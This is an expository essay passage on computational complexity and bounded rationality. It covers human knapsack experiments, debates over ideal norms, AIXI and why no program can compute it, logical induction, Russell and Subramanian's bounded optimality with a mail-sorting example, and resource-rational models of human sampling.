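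### People packing knapsacks

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, tested how people cope with an NP-hard problem when they can't avoid it. They gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, each twice, with four minutes per attempt. Participants clicked on items to add or remove them, and the computer kept track of the total value and weight. Participants earned more money the closer the value came to the maximum possible.

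Participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, whereas a person trying sets at random would have succeeded about 10% of the time. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 74.4% across problems. But the average submission was worth 97.4% of the maximum value, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random.

To predict which problems people would fail on, Murawski and Bossaerts used an algorithm by Sartaj Sahni. Its simplest form is greedy. Of the items that still fit, it keeps adding the one with the most value per unit of weight. Suppose the limit is 10, item A weighs 6 and is worth 9, and items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The greedy method takes A and has no room for anything else, while B and C together are worth 14. If we put B in first and then proceed greedily, we get the best set. This problem has a $k$ of 1, where $k$ is the smallest number of items we have to choose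 by trial and error before the greedy method can complete the best set. The higher $k$ was, the less often participants found the best set. The same relation had appeared in an earlier study with 124 participants and the same problems, and it appeared again in *Not so smart?* (2023), an experiment on drugs that are supposed to sharpen thinking. Participants in that experiment solved 50.3% of eight similar problems.

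The recorded clicks suggest that people tended to start greedily and then exchange items, mostly ones they had just added. A bad early choice often stayed in the knapsack until the end. On average, people submitted or tried out only 14 different full sets, while each problem had about 1,381. Of those who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on the second, which suggests that they hadn't known it was the best.

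Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that the results cast doubt on decision theories in which people always optimise. This is convincing as a claim about exact optimisation, since most attempts failed on problems that a laptop solves instantly. An economist could reply that participants had little reason to look for the exact optimum. Participants earned up to $4 per attempt, in proportion to the value of their solution, so falling 2.6% short of the optimum cost them about ten cents.

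Participants who spent more time and made more moves got closer to the best value, but they weren't more likely to find the best set. Most participants kept searching long after their results had stopped improving. Murawski and Bossaerts take this as a violation of the economic rule that one should stop when further effort no longer brings any benefit. That seems too harsh, because a person who doesn't know the maximum can't tell when there is nothing left to gain.

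### More time and more mistakes

Sahni's $k$ applies only to one algorithm for one problem. Franco (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Computational complexity of decisions*, and Franco and colleagues (2022) looked for measures of difficulty that work for any method and many problems. They turned three NP-hard problems into yes-or-no questions. Participants had to say whether a knapsack could reach a target value, whether a route through all the cities on a map could stay below a certain length, or whether some setting of switches would light every bulb on the screen. The last is a version of 3-SAT in which each bulb stands for a condition.

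| Question | People recruited | Questions and their size | Time limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 20 | 72, with 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |
| Route | 23 | 72, with 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Bulbs and switches | 24 | 64, with 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% |

In each task, half of the formulas or targets were clearly too easy or too hard to meet. The other half were near the threshold where a random question is equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no". For formulas with five variables, this threshold is 4.8 conditions per variable instead of 4.267. Accuracy was lower near the threshold in all three tasks. In the knapsack task, it was 75% near the threshold, compared with 91% and 92% on either side.

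People also spent longer on these questions, by about 12% of the available time for routes and 15% for bulbs. So they noticed that the questions were difficult, or at least behaved as if they did, but the extra effort didn't make up for the difficulty. (With bulbs, the questions with the most conditions took longest of all, probably because there was more to read.)

A second measure is the distance between the target and the best possible result. If the most valuable knapsack is worth 100, it is harder to say whether 101 is possible than whether 150 is. This distance explained 74% of the variation in accuracy across route questions and 47% across knapsack questions, but only 17% across bulb questions.

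Franco and colleagues conclude that difficulty lies partly in the problem itself, whatever method a person uses. They also note that accuracy varied among questions whose answer was "no". No set or route works in any of these, so someone trying combinations at random should have found them all about equally hard. The researchers infer that people can rule out many combinations at once. Another explanation is that people roughly estimate the best achievable value and compare it with the target. Someone doing this would hardly search, but would also make the most mistakes when the two are close. The experiments show that these measures predict mistakes, but we can't yet tell from them whether the mistakes come from an unfinished search.

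As with contradictory beliefs, a "no" should be harder to establish than a "yes", because it requires ruling out every possibility. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024) treats this as a separate source of difficulty. In that study, 20 people answered 56 knapsack questions in a brain scanner and got 78% right. In the 2022 experiments, people spent less time when the answer was "yes", but on the bulb questions they were wrong more often in those cases. Perhaps people who found no solution in time answered "no", which is right only when no solution exists.

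### Why small problems can't show how people scale

None of these experiments shows how human effort grows with the size of a problem. Franco and colleagues kept the size fixed within each task. The knapsack problems in the 2016 study had 10 to 12 items, according to the review *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, so there were at most 4,096 possible sets of items. Success fell as the number of items rose, but very different growth laws give similar results over such a short range. Effort rises by 44% between 10 and 12 items whether it grows with the square of the number of items or by 20% with each added item. At 100 items, the effort would be 100 times that for 10 items under the first law and 13 million times under the second.

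In a 2006 study of the travelling-salesman problem, Matthew Dry and colleagues asked people to draw short round trips through maps of 10 to 120 cities. The time they took grew roughly in proportion to the number of cities. Participants only had to draw a good tour, and human tours on large maps are usually somewhat longer than the shortest one. Sanjeev Arora proved in the 1990s that, on a flat map, getting within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour takes only polynomial time. People's speed is therefore what we would expect if they compute something easier than the shortest tour, and it isn't good evidence that they can solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

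To find out how the time people need grows with the size of a problem, an experimenter would have to increase the number of items or cities over a wide range, hold the standard of success fixed, and measure how long people take to reach it. Time limits would interfere with this measurement, because people under pressure can give up accuracy instead of taking longer. The questions would also have to stay equally close to the threshold, or the larger ones might be easier for other reasons. Even then, the results would cover only the sizes tested, while complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. *Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2019) reports several kinds of thinking in which people's difficulties fit predictions from complexity theory, and one kind of social reasoning in which they don't.

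## Decide what an ideal that cannot be run is still good for

Someone who misses the largest possible plan for Saturday loses a few enjoyable hours, even if nobody could have found that plan in time. So even when a hardness proof refutes the ideal agent as a description of people, the ideal may still be a valid measure of how well they do, though philosophers disagree about this. The question also matters to AI theorists, because they have defined ideal agents that no computer can run.

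### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Cherniak argued against the ideal in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. People have limited time and memory, as his truth-table calculation illustrated, so they cannot meet a norm that requires every valid inference. Many of those inferences would also be useless. The dinner planner who believes that Carl won't come could infer that Carl won't come or the moon is made of cheese, then keep inferring endless variations and never do the shopping. Cherniak requires only that a minimally rational agent make some of the inferences that would help it and remove some of the contradictions among its beliefs. This puts people somewhere between perfect rationality and none, which seems right, but "some" doesn't specify where.

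His argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so it depends on what "can" means. The best plan for Saturday is a list of, say, 40 activities, and anybody can tick those 40 boxes in the sense that a burglar who doesn't know the code can open a safe by dialling the right digits. But neither the planner nor the burglar has a reliable method for finding the right choices. If the principle is about single acts, the planner can do what the ideal demands, so the hardness proof is an excuse only if the principle is about methods.

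Jennifer Carr defends the ideal in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2021), a paper about norms for belief. She takes "ought" to mean the best option given the circumstances that the speaker holds fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because they use the same ranking of possibilities and differ only in which circumstances are held fixed. On Carr's account, ideal theorists and theorists of bounded agents also share a ranking, but only the latter hold limits on memory and speed fixed when they say what somebody ought to believe.

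An obvious complaint, which Carr raises herself, is that a norm everybody violates can't tell a careful thinker from a conspiracy theorist in a tinfoil hat. Her answer is that only the ideal norms depend on neither convention nor context. For the others, somebody has to decide which limits to hold fixed, such as ten seconds of thought or ten years of training, and the verdict on a belief changes with the decision. This is true, but less damaging than it sounds. Once we have fixed a machine, a time limit and a task, the best result that any program can achieve is a mathematical fact. (Bounded optimality starts from this idea.)

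Not everyone wants the two projects to coexist. In *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, Karlan sketches how theorists of bounded thinkers could be more hostile to the ideal.

### Does it help to get closer?

Julia Staffel's 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts* makes a more practical case that an ideal nobody reaches is still worth having if people who get closer to it enjoy more of its benefits.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60%. She should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she lowers both probabilities to 55%, her certain loss falls to 10 cents, and at 50% it disappears. Her error, measured as the sum of squared distances from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false),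 also falls from 0.52 to 0.505 and then to 0.5, whether or not it rains.

But she could also become consistent by keeping 60% for rain and lowering no rain to 40%. If it stays dry, her error is 0.72, worse than when her probabilities were inconsistent. Carr likewise warns that being closer to the ideal may not always be better. The defence works for moving straight to the nearest consistent probabilities, and anyone who extends it to other ways of getting closer to the ideal has to show that they help too.

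An ideal is also useless as a measure unless someone can calculate its result or at least put a limit on it. Murawski and Bossaerts could report how close people came to the best knapsack, even though the participants couldn't run the ideal themselves, because a computer finds the maximum for 12 items instantly. For larger problems, a researcher can often use an upper limit on the best value instead. For some of the ideals in AI theory, researchers can't calculate even an upper limit.

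### An ideal agent for an unknown world

Marcus Hutter proposed the best known of these, AIXI, in 2000. It is an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment, except that some program could produce it. The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, until the last cycle, $m$. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter fits AIXI's rule into one line. If $e_i$ stands for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ together, and $1{:}m$ for all the cycles from the first to the last, the rule is

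$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\, \sum_{e_k}\, \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots\, \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Bigl[\,\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum gives each program that fits a given history of actions, observations and rewards a weight that halves with each extra bit. These weights are used to average the total future reward in the square brackets. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might do next and the maxima select the agent's best action each time, as when the technician worked backwards from the last day.

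Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit everything that has happened so far. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 0 for pressing left and 5 for pressing right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 1 for pressing right, so AIXI presses right.

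The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, and they let the agent learn from very little experience. If a predictor who knew the true probabilities would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, according to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*. But the theory assumes unlimited computation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers an agent with a public key and an encrypted message. AIXI can easily learn to decrypt the message because a short program describes how to recover it, no matter how long that program would take to run.

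It is less clear in what sense AIXI is the best agent. Hutter gives an example in which the first action is a choice between two doors, one leading to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other to hell, where every later reward is 0. The left door leads to heaven in one environment and the right door does in another, so no agent can do well in both. He therefore settles for a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But in a separate 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that always takes the same action, has this property when all computable environments are considered. They also found that an unlucky choice of the universal computer $U$ can make AIXI behave very badly. This weakens the case for treating AIXI as *the* standard, since the formula doesn't specify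 which $U$ to use.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Applying the formula directly requires knowing which programs produce the right output and which run forever without producing it. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this in every case. This doesn't prove that the actions are uncomputable, because another algorithm might find the same actions in a different way.

Leike and Hutter close this gap with an environment designed to punish AIXI. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, the environment could run that program alongside the agent. It would give the agent no reward until the agent did something AIXI would not do, and the highest reward, 1, in every cycle from then on.

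This environment is a program, so AIXI gives it some positive weight from the start, say one in a million. AIXI earns nothing there, and in time the average reward it expects falls below one in a million. But everything that has happened still fits this environment, so its weight is still at least one in a million, and breaking the routine would bring an expected reward of at least that much. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have to break the routine. But the routine is what AIXI does, so this is a contradiction, and no program can compute AIXI's actions.

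Logicians rank uncomputable problems by the level of halting oracle needed to solve them. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A second-level oracle does the same for programs that can consult the first, and so on. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has a chapter on the subject. The table lists the oracle levels that are enough for AIXI and some related ideals.

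| Agent | To act optimally | To come within a fixed small margin |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI as first defined, endless future | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI as first defined, fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a revised value rule, endless future | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 1 | 0 |

A task that needs one level is limit computable: a program can keep revising its answer until it is right, or as close to right as we like. For example, to guess whether another program ever stops, we can run it and answer "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". We are wrong for only a finite time, but while the answer is "no", we can't generally tell whether it will change. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be a useful guide to practical research.

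AIXI as first defined doesn't always pass this test, for two reasons. First, if two actions are equally good, ever better estimates of their values may never show that they are tied, so the agent has to accept an action within a small margin of the best. Second, the original definition for an endless future counts rewards only in futures that never end. If one action earns 1 and then the environment stops, while another earns 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward, the original rule picks the second. Leike and Hutter count rewards as they arrive, which corrects this choice and makes a nearly optimal AIXI limit computable.

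The bottom row of the table suggests that the difficulty comes from learning from scratch among all possible programs, which requires the oracles. An agent that already knows its environment can come within any fixed margin of the optimum by ordinary computation, if the environment never ends and the rule for discounting later rewards is computable. When the agent must learn, even prediction without action requires an oracle. In a companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter place several versions of Solomonoff's method on the same scale, and the original is uncomputable but limit computable.

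### The version with a time limit

Hutter also designed AIXI*tl*, an agent that a computer could run in principle. By a certain measure, it does at least as well as any program of up to $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per cycle.

Before the agent starts, it checks whether each string of a given length is a proof that some program never overestimates its own future reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than $l$ bits. In each cycle, it runs every program for up to $t$ steps to output an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. If a program runs out of time, its estimate is set to 0. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a bad program could have its action chosen every time by giving a very high estimate.

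There can be $2^l$ programs to run, so a cycle takes on the order of

$$t \cdot 2^l$$

steps. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of ordinary text, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. Even if each program needed only a billionth of a second, the agent would take about $3 \times 10^{284}$ years to choose one action. The preparation takes longer still, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Kurt Gödel asked in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann whether one could find proofs of a given length without such a search. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check $2^{1000}$ proofs.

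The guarantee also has gaps. The agent ignores a program that performs well if there is no short proof that the program's estimates are not too high. A program may also have to continue a plan that another program began, which Hutter points out is awkward in the middle of a chess game.

In the paper that introduced the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter wrote that the best conceivable result would be an agent that does as well as any program with $t$ steps while taking only $t$ steps itself. He considered this unrealistic and allowed the extra factor of $2^l$. AIXI*tl* is therefore computable, but it outperforms agents with limited computation by using vastly more computation than they do. This doesn't solve the problem of how an agent should act when its own computation is limited.

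### A market for unproved statements

AIXI is unsure only about its environment, but an agent with limited time must also be unsure about the results of calculations it hasn't done. This brings back the problem of logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, an agent with consistent probabilities has to be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

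Their alternative is a market in which each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement is the price of its share. Meanwhile, a slow procedure outputs one theorem after another. The traders are programs that compute their trades for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

Let $V_n(W)$ be the value of everything a trader has bought and sold by day $n$, if the true statements are the ones listed in $W$. Here $W$ can be any list that doesn't openly contradict the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if, for some fixed amount $b$,

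$$V_n(W) \ge -b \ \text{ for all } n \text{ and } W, \quad \text{but} \quad \sup_{n,\,W} V_n(W) = \infty$$

The trader can lose at most $b$, but its possible gains are unlimited. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market. An agent whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose a computer program produces a single number, and the market prices both "the number is 0" and "the number is 1" at 60 cents. As with the forecaster's rain tickets, a trader can sell both shares for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. If the market keeps making this mistake with new programs, and a trader can spot the pairs quickly, the trader's profits grow without limit. The market must therefore eventually stop mispricing such pairs, even before anyone has had time to run the programs. It also can't keep charging 20 cents for "this digit of π is a 7", because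 a trader who sold 1,000 such shares would take in $200 and pay out about $100. If no fast method predicts the late digits, the price has to approach 10 cents.

Many other good properties follow from the criterion. The probabilities converge, and in the limit they are consistent with one another. The agent comes to know its current probabilities and to trust its future ones more. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that the agent also learns about the outside world as well as Solomonoff's method does, given enough time to think.

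Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is computable. On day $n$, the algorithm takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all traders, caps their losses and merges their trades into one. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist for much the same reason that a Nash equilibrium does, but the existence proof doesn't show how to find them, so the algorithm tries lists of prices until one works. Even with only 30 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about $10^{60}$ possible lists.

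### No promises about today

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is impractical partly because it is slow. Its guarantees also hold only in the limit, or after a time for which the researchers have only poor bounds, so they barely constrain what the agent believes on any given day.

The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices over any finite number of days. If we replace any logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, the result still meets the criterion, because a trader can earn only a finite amount in a finite number of days. An agent that has to act this week could therefore satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about everything it cares about.

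*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction, and David Krueger, lists two further gaps in logical induction. The theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation a given task requires. Both are needed to judge a model of a bounded agent. Still, the theory changes the ideal in one important respect by requiring probabilities to obey the usual laws only where a fast trader could profit from a violation. This norm accounts for limits on computation, at least for the traders.

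### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. It replaces the traders with hypotheses, which are fast programs that each recommend an option and state the reward it will bring. Roughly speaking, a rational agent in this sense tests every such hypothesis infinitely often and follows the ones whose recommendations bring at least the stated reward.

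Suppose the agent can choose each day between 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 50 cents. When the agent tests this hypothesis, it earns only 10 cents on average, so it stops relying on it. It instead follows a hypothesis that recommends the sure 15 cents and predicts exactly that reward. If the sure payment falls to 5 cents, the agent switches to a hypothesis that predicts 10 cents from the ticket. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to value such lotteries at their average reward, whether the outcomes are truly random or only look random to a fast program.

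Testing bad advice costs money, but the agent can do it less and less often. If it tests a hypothesis on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs only 20 tests in the first million days. Again, a guarantee that something happens infinitely often does not imply that it happens on any particular day.

The theory also handles a problem that AIXI can't. AIXI assumes that some program could produce its environment, but no program could produce an environment that contains another AIXI. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that game theory is full of environments that include players who predict the agent. The agents in their theory can play against each other without contradiction. The paper proves a folk theorem, under which a wide range of outcomes can last as long as each player gets at least some guaranteed minimum. An economist who wants a single prediction would therefore have to add further assumptions.

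### Is the ideal a good place to start?

Hutter concedes that his theory offers no practical solution, but argues that a formal theory is often a great step towards solving a problem, even if it is uncomputable. On this view, AIXI is the ideal that practical methods approximate. His best example is MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Its designers kept the outline of the AIXI formula and used it to identify what to replace, but they took the replacements from other work. They replaced the sum over all programs with a far smaller class of models from data compression, and the complete look-ahead with a sampling method that had worked well in computer Go.

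Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian are more sceptical in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They suspect that designs that would make perfect decisions if computation took no time "may not provide good starting points" for building the best agent that a limited machine can run. They say they believe this but haven't proved it.

The Saturday problem shows how they could be right. Suppose there are 100 activities, each of which clashes with at most three others, and the person has time to look at about 1,000 plans. An ideal agent could compare all $2^{100}$ plans. If the person imitates this by going through the plans in order, starting with those that use only the first few activities, the first 1,024 plans are all the combinations of the first ten activities, so the best of them contains at most ten. As we saw, keeping an activity, dropping whatever clashes with it and repeating guarantees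 at least 25, without comparing any plans.

Both methods aim to keep as many activities as possible, and by the ideal's standard, keeping 25 is still better than keeping 10. We can use the ideal to rank results, as expected of a theory that specifies a function but not the steps for computing it. But it gives no reason to think that a good method for a slow machine will resemble a perfect method for an infinitely fast one. In this case, imitating the ideal keeps fewer activities than following a simple rule.

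## Replace the ideal with the best program for a given machine

The simple rule for Saturday did well because it suited a person with time to look at about 1,000 plans. The ideal doesn't account for thinking time. One way to correct this is to count the time spent thinking against each decision. Another is to judge the program that makes the decisions rather than each decision separately.

### Thinking has a price

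The statistician I. J. Good took the first approach in 1971. He distinguished ordinary maximising, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose the walker with the umbrella has a weather map from which she could work out for certain whether it will rain. If she ignores the map, she takes the umbrella and her expected utility is 5. If she studies it, she takes the umbrella only when it will rain, which is 60% of the time, and her expected utility before subtracting the effort of studying is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A type II rational walker therefore studies the map if that effort reduces her utility by less than 2.

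Working out the best way to decide also takes time, and perhaps an agent should first decide whether it is worth working out. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. The first problem is how much to save. A fuller version includes the ways of deciding how much to save, the next includes the ways of choosing among those, and so on without end. Each version describes the saver's situation more completely than the last, but it takes much more work to solve, and the benefits soon diminish.

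Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that the saver stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad objects that satisficing needs an aspiration level, and the saver can spend time choosing that too. Economists such as Barton Lipman have instead looked for the limit of the infinite series of problems. Such a limit doesn't always contain a sensible solution, and it hardly resembles a problem that a person with little time could face.

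*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* argues for judging each level separately. Suppose someone looking for a hotel room takes the first one that costs less than $150 and is within five miles of a conference. She rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely adequate one for $149. On Thorstad's view, her booking was irrational, but her method may have been rational, because comparing every hotel would have taken more effort than it was worth. This also weakens the regress, because if the quality of a method depends on what it achieves and how much effort it takes, somebody can use a good method without having deliberated about it.

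Russell and Subramanian object to type II rationality for a different reason. As they read Good, the agent must find the best possible deliberation for each decision. In chess, this means examining exactly those positions that lead to the best move before time runs out. Finding those positions may take far longer than choosing a move. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for how far a chess program should look ahead, but it was far from optimal, and his definition doesn't justify using such a rule for a single move. The rule makes sense only as part of a program that has to play many moves.

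### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian therefore propose bounded optimality, which applies to programs. Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of all programs it can run. The designer has a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments in which the machine might have to work, each with a probability $p(E)$. If the machine runs program $l$ in environment $E$, a certain history $h(l, M, E)$ unfolds, and the utility function $U$ measures how good it is. The value of the program is

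$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U\bigl(h(l, M, E)\bigr)$$

and an agent is bounded optimal if its program has the highest value:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

This formula contains no separate penalty for deliberation. The environment keeps changing while the machine computes, so a slow program produces a worse history. A chess program that always finds the best move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long loses on time. This also stops the regress, because a program that thinks about how to think does so on the same machine and the same clock as the rest of its computation.

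Unlike the ideal agent, the best program for a given machine certainly exists. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 67,108,864 bits. It can hold at most $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected results at tournament chess, though they don't identify which.

### Sorting mail against the clock

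They do find the best program for a much simpler machine, which sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. The machine must send each letter to a delivery bin or the reject bin before the next one arrives, or the letters jam. The arrival times are unpredictable.

The machine has several recognition procedures, some fast and some accurate. It runs them one after another. When the next letter arrives, it uses the answer from the most accurate procedure that has finished. Suppose there are three procedures (the numbers are close to an example in the paper):

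| Procedure | Time needed | Share of postcodes it reads correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 30% |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 50% |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 70% |

If the next letter always came after exactly six seconds, the best program would run the medium procedure alone. If there were no deadline but every second carried a fixed penalty, the best program would again be a single procedure, the one with the highest accuracy minus its total time penalty.

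The answer changes when the deadline is uncertain. Let the next letter arrive at any moment within ten seconds, with each moment equally likely. The medium procedure finishes in time for half of the letters and reads half of those correctly, so its value is 0.25. The slow one finishes in time for 30% of the letters and reads 70% of them correctly, which gives 0.21. But the machine can run the fast procedure first and then the medium one. It has the fast answer between seconds 2 and 7 and the medium answer from second 7 on, so the program's value is

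$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

No other order or selection does better. An ideal agent would not need the fast procedure, because it could get the slow procedure's answer immediately.

In a larger simulation, Russell and Subramanian used 40 neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds to run. When letters came at an average rate of six a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, without additional hardware. In further tests, its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. The simulation assumed a particular relation between a network's running time and its accuracy, so the 7% might not hold for a real sorter. The optimality proof also covers only sequences of the given procedures, so a completely different program on the same chip could still be better.

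### Allowing for a faster machine

The best program for one machine may no longer be the best after a small upgrade. Complexity theorists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors in running times. Russell and Subramanian do the same in a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $kM$ be a machine like $M$ but $k$ times as fast, and let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$. A program $l$ meets the standard if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

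$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

So $l$ does at least as well on the faster machine, in complex environments, as any program does on the original machine. One special case is an algorithm that solves a problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor.

This slack lets a designer write a single program without knowing the deadlines. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and joins them in sequence. For any time $t$ of at least a second, the first deadline in the series that is no earlier than $t$ is less than $2t$. Running every program up to that deadline's takes less than $4t$ in total, since each deadline is twice the one before. On a machine four times as fast, they all finish by time $t$, and the last is at least as good as any program the original machine could have finished by then.

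For the mail sorter, the joined program does nothing for the first deadline, then runs the fast procedure twice and the slow one once. On the original machine this takes 11 seconds, so the slow answer always comes too late and the program's value is 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the best sequence. On a machine four times as fast, the slow answer is ready after 2.75 seconds and the program's value rises to about 0.58.

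Russell and Subramanian also hope that designers can build complicated agents out of parts that meet the weaker standard, much as programmers combine efficient algorithms. They report that this already works for some simple ways of combining parts. The drawback of the weaker standard is that $k$ can be large. A theorist can ignore a constant factor, but a post office with one slow machine gains nothing from knowing that its program would be excellent on a machine 1,000 times as fast.

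### Applying the idea to people

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to human minds, with the brain as the machine. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that a theorist should first state the problem that a mental ability solves, and then list the operations that the mind could use and what they cost. The third step is to derive the best method under these assumptions. The theorist then compares its predictions with experiments and revises the assumptions if they don't match. For a brain $B$ in environment $E$, the best heuristic is

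$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid s_0, h, E, B\bigr] \Bigr)$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of heuristics the brain can carry out, and $s_0$ is what the person observes and believes at the start. The cost depends on the time $t_h$ the heuristic takes, the mental resources $\rho$ it occupies, and the value $\lambda$ of using those resources for something else.

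Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied this reasoning to how many possibilities a person should imagine before acting. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays 1 point and the other nothing. The evidence changes with each choice, and to keep the sums easy, assume the probability it gives that the left option pays is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person doesn't calculate this probability but can imagine outcomes, or samples, each of which favours the left option with that probability. The person then picks the option that the most samples favour. Each sample takes one second to imagine, and carrying out the choice takes ten seconds.

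| Samples | Correct choices | Seconds per choice | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a blind guess) | 50% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 67% | 11 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 70% | 13 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 71% | 15 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 75% | 111 | 0.4 |

The best policy is to imagine one outcome and act on it. At the best rate a second is worth about 0.06 points, so this is the value of $\lambda$. The first sample adds 0.17 points on average and costs 0.06. Two more samples would add 0.03 and cost 0.12. In this example, one sample remains best as long as the action takes between 3 and 39 times as long as a sample. (Lieder and Griffiths summarise the result differently, as one sample being best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. Here a blind guess is better still below that ratio.)

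This might explain why people seem to use very few samples, while statisticians often use hundreds or thousands to approximate a Bayesian answer. In an experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, more than 100 people learned to sort items into two categories. Their average answers closely matched those of a Bayesian who weighs all possible rules, but each person seemed to follow only one or a few rules. If each sample takes time or effort, we should expect both patterns.

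The calculation assumes that drawing a sample takes little computation, which may not be true. An agent that could draw even one sample from the assignments that make a set of beliefs true could solve SAT. So a theory in which people use one sample per decision can still be intractable if the evidence rules out nearly everything the person might imagine.

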